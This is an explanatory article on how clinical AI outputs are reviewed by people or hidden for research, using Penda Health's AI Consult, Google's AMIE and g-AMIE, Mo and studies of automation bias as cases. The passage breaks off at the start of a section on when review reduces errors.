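# Human review and hidden outputs in clinical AI: who sees what the model says, what is logged for research only, and who answers for it

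## What are human review and hidden outputs in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that takes data about a patient and returns an output that a clinician or the patient could act on, such as a risk score, an alert, a draft message, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) or a management plan (the proposed tests, treatment and follow-up). Human review means that people check these outputs. A hidden output is one about a real patient that somebody withholds from the patient, the treating clinician (the professional responsible for that patient's care) or both.

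Hospitals and researchers usually hide outputs on purpose while they evaluate whether a tool works. An output they store only for that evaluation is a research-only output.

### The path of one output

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a supervised internship. The officer types notes about, say, a child with a fever. When the officer clicks out of the field, the record system sends everything written so far, along with instructions and a summary of local guidelines, to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such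 as ChatGPT. Within about three seconds the model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern, yellow means a moderate concern and red means a safety-critical one.

Penda decided who would see the model's responses. It showed red outputs to the officer as a pop-up, and yellow ones as a bell that the officer could open or ignore. Patients never saw the interface. Penda's clinical leaders could inspect inputs, colours and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. For roughly half of the officers, Penda ran the tool in shadow mode, in which it produced the same kinds of warning and logged its responses but showed the officers nothing.

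Other developers have arranged the readers differently. Alan, a French health insurer, added a chatbot called Mo to its medical chat service. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) says that the patient can read each message immediately and a doctor has up to 15 minutes to review it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's g-AMIE, whose proposed diagnosis and plan go first to a physician and reach the patient only after the physician authorizes them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 study at a Boston clinic, where a supervising physician watched every chat between a patient and a diagnostic chatbot for safety. This physician was never the doctor the patient went on to see.

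The patient, the treating clinician, a safety supervisor or the research team may read an output, and someone has to decide separately whether each of them sees it. An output may also go unread, because a person has to open the log, and a research team may not do so until long after the patient's illness is over.

### Four points of human review

People can check an AI's output while the AI is interacting with the patient, before the output is released, when the clinician gets an alert that they may override, or in a later audit.

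Review during the interaction is live supervision, in which a clinician follows the exchange and can interrupt. Mo's doctors give each message one of four ratings. One rating hides the message from the patient and requires the doctor to take over the conversation, which Mo never resumes. The weakness is the delay, since a patient may read a bad message and act on it before the doctor intervenes. The Boston supervisors watched on a shared screen, which removes the delay but occupies one physician per chat.

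Under sign-off review, the patient waits for medical advice until a physician has reviewed it. g-AMIE interviews the patient while a second software agent checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. The system then writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues tested this in 60 scenarios with patient actors, so we can only infer how well it would work in a busy clinic.

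With an overridable alert, the reviewer is the treating clinician, who sees the alert while working. A Penda officer had to acknowledge a red pop-up before going on, but could then leave everything unchanged. The timing of the check mattered a great deal. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back.

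An audit comes too late to help the patients whose records are reviewed, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows. Penda's quality team scored 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe responses. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a physician panel reviewed 1,469 records from an LLM tool in 16 Kenyan clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. At that rate, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain several harmful recommendations, so chance does not explain why the two audits differ. They may differ because of the reviewers, the definitions of harm or the versions of the software.

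Hospitals can combine these points, with different people at each. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the radiologist overrides a wrong output in one patient's report, a clinical safety officer looks for trends across many reports, and a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. How much checking a task needs depends on what can go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, suggests that an audit may be enough for administrative work, while diagnosis and treatment call for stronger control beforehand. It adds that human review is only nominal if the reviewer has no time to question the outputs or no reliable way to spot errors.

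Writers use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" inconsistently. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a human in the loop reviews an output and decides whether and how to use it, while a human on the loop checks a tool after it has acted. The researchers Baum and Laux, whose scheme is summarized in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), consider a person in the loop only if the process cannot produce an output without that person, and on the loop if the process runs by itself and the person can correct it. A radiologist who may override a finished AI reading is in the loop by the first definition and arguably on the loop by the second. Medicine commonly uses a broad sense, in which a human is in the loop whenever a person can check, change or stop an output before it affects care. This broad sense doesn't specify what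 the person sees or how much time they have to act on it.

### Four kinds of hidden output

Some studies, called silent trials, run a model on live patient data in its intended setting while nobody giving care sees its outputs. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes an example at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the children's heart services in the first half of 2024, and the hospital stored the predictions out of the clinicians' sight. The definition in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires the outputs to stay out of the medical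 record, which is a sensible precaution because anyone who treats the patient later may open the record.

In other studies, only the comparison group's outputs are hidden. Penda used shadow mode this way to learn how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, and whether showing the alerts made any difference. In the first month, officers who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than officers who did not. Without the hidden alerts, Penda would have had no baseline and might have assumed the tool was working just because it was in use. Not every comparison group has hidden outputs, though. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at the same clinics in which control-group officers worked with the feature disabled.

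A study can also withhold one part of a system's output while showing the rest. The Boston chatbot's list of possible diagnoses went to patients and doctors, but its management plan went only into a research log. A hidden output like this is easy to overlook because everyone involved can see that an AI is being used and may reasonably assume they have seen everything it produced.

The remaining hidden outputs are by-products. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a framework for running models inside medical records, points out that some tools display a result only when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so lower scores are generated but not seen. Chatbots also generate intermediate reasoning. The Boston system revised its list of diagnoses between turns of the conversation, and the researchers reviewed those drafts later. Such material stays out of sight because of a decision about the display,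 perhaps without anyone ever having decided to hide it from a particular patient.

A hidden output is different from an unread one. A yellow bell that an officer never opens helps the patient no more than an alert recorded only in a log, but the officer had the chance to open it and the responsibility that comes with that chance.

### Measuring whether a warning is right

Three measures recur in studies of alerts:

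- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right.

*Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy figures for two tools for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of cases in an outside evaluation, a sensitivity of 33%. Another system, TREWS, had a positive predictive value of about 27%, so nearly three in four of its alerts were false.

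No single measure is enough to judge a model. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. In its first silent trial, the model had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero, because it flagged all 523 kidneys. Only 136 were obstructed, so about 26% of its warnings were right. The owners of most tools can move the warning threshold, which also determines how many scores stay hidden. Lowering it catches more true cases but produces more false alarms.

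### The committee and the board

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews a study of people before it starts. It weighs the risks against what the study could teach, decides what patients must be told and must agree to, and can demand changes or refuse approval. The committee is therefore the natural body to ask who will read a study's hidden outputs and when.

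A safety monitoring board is an independent group that reviews a trial's data as they accumulate. In the randomized trial at Penda, which enrolled 9,691 patients, the investigators had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. The board held scheduled reviews, including one after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend that the investigators change, suspend or end the trial. The trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent review found no causal link to the tool.

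Monitoring boards of this kind review events and totals. A correct warning that is only logged does not show up in either, at least until the patient is harmed, so the board is unlikely to help that patient in time.

### Why hide an output, and why not

Hiding an output protects patients from a tool that nobody has yet shown to work. For example, the kidney model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on stored data, but it flagged every kidney in the clinic. Because the clinicians could not see the predictions, no infant's care changed. Official authorization is a weak substitute for this kind of test. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness (HealthDay, 2026).

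Hiding a model's output from doctors also keeps it from affecting the outcomes used to test the model. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis, the doctor sees the warning and gives antibiotics, and the patient stays well. The warning may have saved the patient's life, but it looks like a false alarm in the data. If the doctor never sees the warning, researchers can compare the prediction with what happened under ordinary care.

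When a model's outputs are hidden, a correct warning may go unread. Papareddy and colleagues object that silent deployment can withhold "potentially actionable insights" from patients, and that this strains both informed consent and equipoise, the real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better for patients. For sepsis, they cite a 7.6% rise in mortality for each hour that proper treatment is delayed after blood pressure has fallen. If a tool with the 27% positive predictive value of TREWS produced 100 alerts, hiding them would spare 73 patients a false alarm and perhaps a needless course of antibiotics, but it would also keep 27 correct warnings from clinicians. The harm would be smaller than 27 missed cases, since clinicians would recognize some of those patients unaided and an earlier warning would change nothing for others, but nobody can know in advance which patients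 would have benefited from the alert.

The case for hiding a model's warnings depends on what people already know about the model. If it has never been used on live patients, there is little reason to pay attention to its warnings, and hiding them is easy to defend. This gets harder with each month of good results, because the researchers are logging more and more warnings that they themselves have reason to believe.

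As a middle course, a study can keep its outputs from the treating clinician but have someone else read them, with an escalation rule fixed in advance for when a hidden output must be disclosed, by whom and to whom. This takes staff time and makes the measurement less clean, because every disclosure changes the care that the researchers wanted to observe undisturbed.

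## How did one clinic divide an AI's outputs between patients, doctors and researchers?

From April to November 2025, some patients at Healthcare Associates, a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, chatted with an AI before an urgent care visit. The chatbot was Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which runs on the company's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Brodeur and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the chats were safe and workable. They also assessed the quality of AMIE's diagnoses and plans, and kept the plans hidden while they did so.

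One hundred patients signed a consent form and completed a chat up to five days before their appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician. The study had no comparison group. Google's parent company paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

### Who saw what

AMIE took each patient through five phases. It asked about the main complaint, took a history, checked its understanding with the patient, presented possible diagnoses and answered remaining questions. During the chat it kept running notes with a patient summary, a working differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. After the chat it produced a summary for the treating clinician and a management plan for the researchers.

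| Output | Patient | Safety supervisor | Treating clinician | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Live | Live, on a shared screen | Transcript before the visit | Yes |
| Summary | Not reported | Not reported | Before the visit, with the transcript | Yes |
| Differential diagnosis | Near the end of the chat | On the shared screen | In the transcript | Yes |
| Management plan | No | Not on the shared screen | No | Yes |
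| Intermediate reasoning | No | Not on the shared screen | No | Yes |

The clinic booked 26 of the 100 patients with residents, so their "treating clinician" was a doctor still in training. A senior physician had to oversee the resident's final plan, but the study team sent the transcript only to the resident.

The team withheld the intermediate reasoning from clinicians because it was too long to read before a visit. They give no such reason for withholding the plan, but one plausible reason is that AMIE could not open the patient's medical record or examine anybody, so its plan would have been risky to give a busy doctor as a recommendation. Hiding the plan also allowed a cleaner comparison with the clinician's own.

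### How the supervision worked

The team screened patients heavily before any of them used the chatbot. Triage staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen with the supervisor.

Seven board-certified internists shared the supervising. Once a chat began, the supervisor's camera and microphone were off. They had instructions to interrupt if any of these occurred:

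- an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
- significant emotional distress from the interaction with the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, as the supervisor judged it from the conversation
- a request from the patient to end the session.

The criterion about clinical harm is deliberately broad so that supervisors could act on unforeseen problems. However, the number of stops therefore depends partly on what the seven doctors thought was worth an interruption.

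When the chat ended, the supervisor stayed on the call to answer the patient's concerns and correct any errors they had noticed. This debrief was good for the patients but makes the results harder to interpret. Supervisors had less reason to interrupt the chat over a moderate mistake, because they could correct it a few minutes later. Patients also filled in their survey after the debrief, so their more positive attitude to AI may be partly due to the friendly physician who had just cleared things up.

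The study began with a pilot of ten patients and five senior physicians. Recruitment then paused, as planned, until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was effective. They made no changes to the protocol, and the study resumed. Ten chats are enough to test whether the screen sharing works and whether supervisors know what to do, but far too few to find a rare danger.

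### What zero stops in 100 conversations means

No supervisor stopped a chat under the four criteria. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) present this in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* as evidence that AMIE's conversations were safe in this setting. It is some evidence of safety, but it did not mean that the chats were free of errors.

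Brodeur and colleagues' preprint of March 2026 lists three occasions when a supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to check for a possible emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had referred to a past operation as a future one.

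*The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. News accounts of that version give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one chat with a hallucination and five with added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The two versions may count remarks differently. Either way, several patients left better informed because a doctor had been listening, and it matters that advice on when to go to an emergency department is clear.

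Hits Radio also reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility, which made the patient anxious. Distress was one of the stop criteria, but no supervisor stopped that chat. Perhaps the anxiety only showed after the call, when live supervision could no longer catch it.

Another 14 patients started a chat but did not count as completing it. Seven had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, and the system failed for five. The other two met the exclusion criteria because they had booked an appointment for one complaint but wanted to discuss another, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Neither counted as a safety stop. But if this happened twice in 114 chats in a carefully screened study, it would happen regularly in an ordinary clinic, and AMIE would be talking to patients it had not been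 validated for.

Even if we take the zero at face value, a short calculation shows how much it leaves open. Suppose every chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, independently of the others. The chance that 100 chats in a row need none is (1 − *p*)^100. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

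What the supervisors saw is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. By the rule of three, the upper bound after *n* trials with no events is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were 1%, a study of this size would still record no events 37% of the time.

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. If each had started with a chat, a stop rate at the upper bound of 2.95% would have meant about 43 stops. To lower that bound to one in 1,000, the researchers would need around 3,000 chats without a stop.

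The calculation also assumes that all 100 chats tested the same model, but the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats. The research servers had become too slow. The team expected very little loss of quality, and that may well be right, but they report the results for the two models together. Taken separately, each model has a clean run of about 50 chats, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. The safety pause came after the first ten patients, so it covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

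The bound also does not apply to unsupervised use. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues concede that this probably kept them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Nobody in the study was sent to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE handles such cases safely with real patients. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in Britain, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without close supervision and a conversation with a doctor afterwards. She is right, and a larger study with the same supervision could not show this either.

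### How the researchers graded the hidden plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. They also extracted the treating clinician's differential diagnosis and management plan, so the team could compare AMIE's plan with the clinician's.

To keep the raters from telling which was which, the team made the two look alike. They cut the longer list of diagnoses, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both plans in a chatbot's style, under the headings of diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. They told it to write exactly two steps under each heading, each 10 to 20 words long, without adding or removing anything.

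No rewrite can follow all of these instructions if a plan contains five tests or no treatment. Condensing a long list of tests into two lines could also make an excessive plan look more modest than it was. When the team audited 30 cases, they flagged one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes in AMIE's rewritten outputs, and none in the clinicians'. The problem isn't severe, but it means that raters scored some text that differed from what AMIE had produced.

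Eight board-certified internists rated the plans, with three internists for each patient. They saw the two plans in random order without labels, scored each on five-point scales and then compared them side by side. The team used the median of the three scores.

Some raters had also been supervisors, so the team made sure nobody rated a case they had supervised. This was sensible, because a supervisor might recognize AMIE's diagnoses from the chat and might be inclined to rate a case well after allowing it to continue. The raters were still not outsiders, since all eight co-authored the paper.

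The table shows how many of the 98 plans from each side received the highest mark and how many received an unfavourable one.

| Quality | AMIE: highest mark | Clinicians: highest mark | AMIE: unfavourable | Clinicians: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 64 | 74 | 4 | 0 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 66 | 86 | 4 | 0 |
| Practicality | 73 | 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0 |

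In the side-by-side comparison, raters preferred the clinician's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated the other 47 equal. On the separate scales, the clinicians did better on practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004), differences that would rarely arise by chance if the two were equal. The differences in appropriateness and safety were not statistically significant.

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam attribute the clinicians' advantage to their access to the record, the physical examination and their experience of working in that clinic. This is plausible, because a doctor who has just examined a sore knee can often do without the scan that a chatbot would suggest as a precaution. But it remains a guess until somebody gives AMIE the same information and repeats the comparison.

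I would not rely on the safety result. Two unfavourable plans against none is too little data to show either that AMIE and the clinicians differ in safety or that they are equally safe. Two in 98 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Using the median mark could also hide errors, because the median is unfavourable only if at least two of the three raters give a low mark. If one rater spotted a dangerous drug interaction and the other two missed it, the plan would count as safe. For rare and serious errors, the lowest mark would be more informative than the median.

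The blinding was also weaker than it sounds. Brodeur and colleagues call it robust because raters correctly guessed the source in only 59% of cases. But raters made a guess in only 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The same group of raters also graded the chat transcripts, which contain AMIE's diagnoses, and this may have helped them identify the source in some cases.

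Patients and clinicians did see AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, which usually included the final diagnosis. It was among the first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 and first in 55. In 52 of the cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. It rested on clinical judgement, and the treating clinician may have read AMIE's list first. A clinician who sees "muscle strain" at the top of the list may be a little more likely to record it, which would inflate AMIE's measured accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher in these cases, although they may just have been easier. It was still high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, so the list's influence on clinicians can't explain the whole result.

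### Where the boundary leaked

Hiding the management plan only partly protected it from this circularity, because some of its contents could still reach the clinician through the chat transcript. If a patient asked, AMIE would suggest next steps that the clinician might want to discuss, and the clinician later received the transcript. AMIE kept a draft plan in its notes during the chat, so these suggestions probably overlapped with the plan in the research log.

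Brodeur and colleagues do not report how many patients received such suggestions, so the size of the leak is unknown. It appears to have mattered, though. In 25 of 44 survey responses, clinicians who had read the transcript or summary said that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in the visit. The "clinician's plan" in the comparison was therefore sometimes made with AMIE's help.

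It's unclear which side this favoured. Brodeur and colleagues argue that it favoured the clinicians, because they could draw on AMIE's work as well as their own. But if clinicians adopted AMIE's suggestions, the two plans would become more alike, which would inflate the number of ties (47) and make AMIE look closer to the doctors than it was.

Clinicians did not always see the output meant for them. They returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those 60 they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. A clinician is known to have read AMIE's output in 44 visits, fewer than half of the total, and it is unknown whether one read it in the 38 visits without surveys. The chatbot was not connected to the clinic's medical record, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, and some clinicians received it when they were not preparing for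 visits.

The table therefore shows who was allowed to see each output. To find out who actually read an output, a study has to record when people open it.

Corrections could get lost in the same way. Any corrections a supervisor made in the debrief were spoken, after the text chat had ended. The clinician received the transcript and an automatic summary, but Brodeur and colleagues do not say whether the clinician also received the supervisor's corrections.

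The researchers could have made the design cleaner without much more difficulty, either by asking clinicians to write down a provisional plan before opening the transcript or by barring AMIE from discussing next steps. Google's later-review version, g-AMIE, already withholds individual advice during the chat. That restriction would have made the chats less useful to patients, a real drawback in a study that was mainly about whether patients and doctors could use AMIE.

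### What a plan nobody used can tell us

The researchers learned from the hidden plans at little risk to patients. Google had been developing AMIE's ability to plan treatment over several visits, which Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. The Boston log added plans for 98 real patients with ordinary complaints. These plans were mostly reasonable but less economical than a doctor's, and the few that raters marked as unsafe or inappropriate never reached a clinician as recommendations.

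Clinicians in this study didn't see AMIE's plans, so the log can't show what would have happened if they had. The effect of a plan depends on who reads it. If AMIE proposed an unnecessary scan, one clinician might cross it out in a few seconds, while another who was running late might order it. The plan would get the same mark for cost-effectiveness in both cases, because the raters judge what would follow if somebody carried it out as written. A mediocre plan could also help by reminding the clinician of a test they had forgotten.

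The researchers' use of the intermediate reasoning has the same limit. They found that AMIE's stated confidence rose during a chat whether or not it was moving toward the right diagnosis, and concluded that showing clinicians the reasoning would be unlikely to improve their diagnoses. The finding is a useful warning against trusting AMIE's confidence, though another Gemini model did the turn-by-turn scoring. The conclusion about clinicians goes further than the evidence, since no clinician in the study read the reasoning. A clinician who did might have ignored the confidence figures and still picked up a useful question to ask.

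In the side-by-side ratings, the raters judged AMIE's hidden plan to be much better than the plan in the patient's record for five patients. This doesn't mean that the five came to harm, and the raters did not mark any clinician's plan as unsafe. But the rating took place at least eight weeks after the visit, when most urgent care complaints are over, and Brodeur and colleagues mention no rule for passing on anything important found in a hidden plan.

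The researchers write in the published study, as quoted by Hits Radio, that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". To find out whether the plans would help, researchers would have to show them to some clinicians but not others and track what happened to both groups of patients. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say larger studies with controlled comparisons are coming.

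## Who reviews an AI's outputs, and do they catch its mistakes?

A physician watched every chat in the Boston study, which protected patients but saved doctors no time. A service that wants to treat more patients with the same staff has to let doctors review chats later, read summaries or check only a sample. All of these arrangements rely on the doctor noticing when the AI is wrong. In experiments where the outputs contained deliberate errors, many doctors missed them. Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct outputs.

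### Reading along, signing off and taking over

Alan offers its chatbot Mo as an option and keeps high-risk complaints away from it. A supervising doctor rates each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it, then reads the whole transcript at the end and writes a summary for the patient. Lizée and colleagues compared Mo with the ordinary chat service in a randomized experiment of 926 cases over three weeks. Patients were slightly more satisfied with Mo (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), and doctors rated 95% of its 298 complete conversations as good or excellent. These results are for Mo with doctors supervising it, and the experiment did not test how patients would fare with Mo alone.

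Therabot is a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave 106 adults access to it for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. Staff checked Therabot's messages after they were sent, and Vedadi and colleagues note that a conversation could pass to a clinician within minutes. Staff stepped in 15 times over a safety concern, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice, that the participant could already have read.

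Mo and Therabot both need staff on duty whenever patients are chatting. Google's g-AMIE avoids this by letting the physician review the finished interview at a convenient time, but the patient has to wait. At K Health, an American online clinic, a chatbot also interviews the patient first, and a clinician reads the transcript before talking to the patient.

ASHABot is a chatbot that answers questions from community health workers in India, who have only a few weeks' training. If it can't answer, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This uses very little expert time, but if the chatbot gives a wrong answer instead of passing the question on, the nurse-midwives never see it.

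| System | When a person looks | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply | Edit or hide a reply, take over | A doctor must be available for every chat |
| Therabot trial | After each message has gone out | Contact the participant, correct the reply | The participant may act first |
| g-AMIE | After the interview, before any advice | Edit, approve or request a follow-up | The patient waits |
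| ASHABot | When the chatbot cannot answer | Vote on an answer | Confident errors go unseen |

A reviewer's power to intervene is of little use if the reviewer cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. Vedadi and colleagues tested whether reviewers could do so with g-AMIE's outputs.

### What happened when physicians edited g-AMIE's work

The team commissioned 60 scenarios for patient actors. Half involved conditions that physician associates are expected to handle on their own under British guidance, and the rest did not. The actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to interview by text, withhold individual advice, and draft a case note and a message to the patient.

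Twenty more experienced physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the drafts. They did not know whether a person or an AI had done the interview, and the team told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. They could edit everything except the transcript. A panel of 19 other physicians graded the work before and after the edits.

g-AMIE's drafts were better than those of either human group. According to an automated rater, its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. This comparison is hard on the humans. They had no training for an unusual task, and physicians are used to telling patients what they think as they go along. The physicians kept to the ban on advice in only 71.7% of chats, compared with 90.0% for g-AMIE and 91.7%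 for the other group.

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Across its 60 scenarios, their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four, reduced it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. Their edits to the human drafts helped more often, improving the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career physicians' scenarios and ten of the other group's. This may be partly because the human drafts had more room for improvement.

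This is weak evidence that review does harm. Editing made no statistically significant difference to the panel's grades for diagnoses and plans. The reviewers and the panel may also have wanted different things from a note. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and a grader could easily mark a note down for that. Still, the result counts against assuming that a physician's approval adds quality, even though the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit in about 40% of the sections they read.

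Reviewers were better at correcting factual errors. Like the human groups, g-AMIE sometimes put things in the note that did not match the interview. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The team found that reviewers could consistently correct such mistakes. They could check the note against the transcript beside it, but they had nothing on the screen that could settle whether a diagnosis should be ranked second or fourth.

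Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation. The full consultations come from an earlier study in which physicians also worked by text chat, so a comparison with a ten-minute conversation in a clinic might look quite different. The figure also excludes time spent on any follow-up consultation that a reviewer requested. In interviews, reviewers described the work as demanding and wanted a way to contact the patient directly. g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than those written by people, because there was more to read.

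### Physicians given wrong advice

The g-AMIE reviewers did not know who had written the drafts. In practice, clinicians usually know they are reading a machine's output, and some will accept it without enough checking, which is called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among Physicians Trained in AI* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Physicians given the error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage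 points.

Only half of the flawed group's cases contained an error. If its physicians did as well as the other group on the other half, the loss on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. The physicians could ignore the suggestions, and a tool that is wrong half the time ought to make people suspicious. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect good advice that the flawed group didn't receive rather than damage from the bad advice.

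*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an older and larger experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, they diagnosed 73.0% correctly. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Wrong advice can therefore leave clinicians less accurate than no advice, and in this experiment the harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the accurate one.

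Checking a draft is a different task from making a diagnosis, and probably the more common one, since medical record systems now offer AI drafts of replies to patients. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages in a simulated record system. Four of the AI drafts contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician addressed all four errors.

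The experiment had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show whether using drafts leads to more errors. The physicians may also have been less careful because no real patients were waiting for an answer. Still, they missed about two thirds of the errors, even though they were doing a short task rather than clearing an inbox at the end of a long day. Clinicians treating real patients did only a little better. In the audit of 16 Kenyan clinics, they kept at most 42% of the harmful recommendations out of the final notes.

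### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to be able to do the task without the AI, and people may get worse at tasks they hand over. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen in real time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. The centres used AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could check how the doctors did without it.

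The study included 1,443 of these unassisted colonoscopies, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the tool arrived and 22.4% after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six points in three months is perhaps too large to be explained by loss of skill alone. The study was observational, so the patients who had an unassisted examination after the tool arrived may have differed from those examined before. A change in workload could also have made the doctors less thorough. Or the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the marks on the screen. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the effect on a patient examined without the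 tool would be the same. A randomized study that followed the same doctors for longer could separate these explanations.

### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on the AI's error rate (*e*), the share of errors the reviewer catches (*c*) and the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils (*s*).

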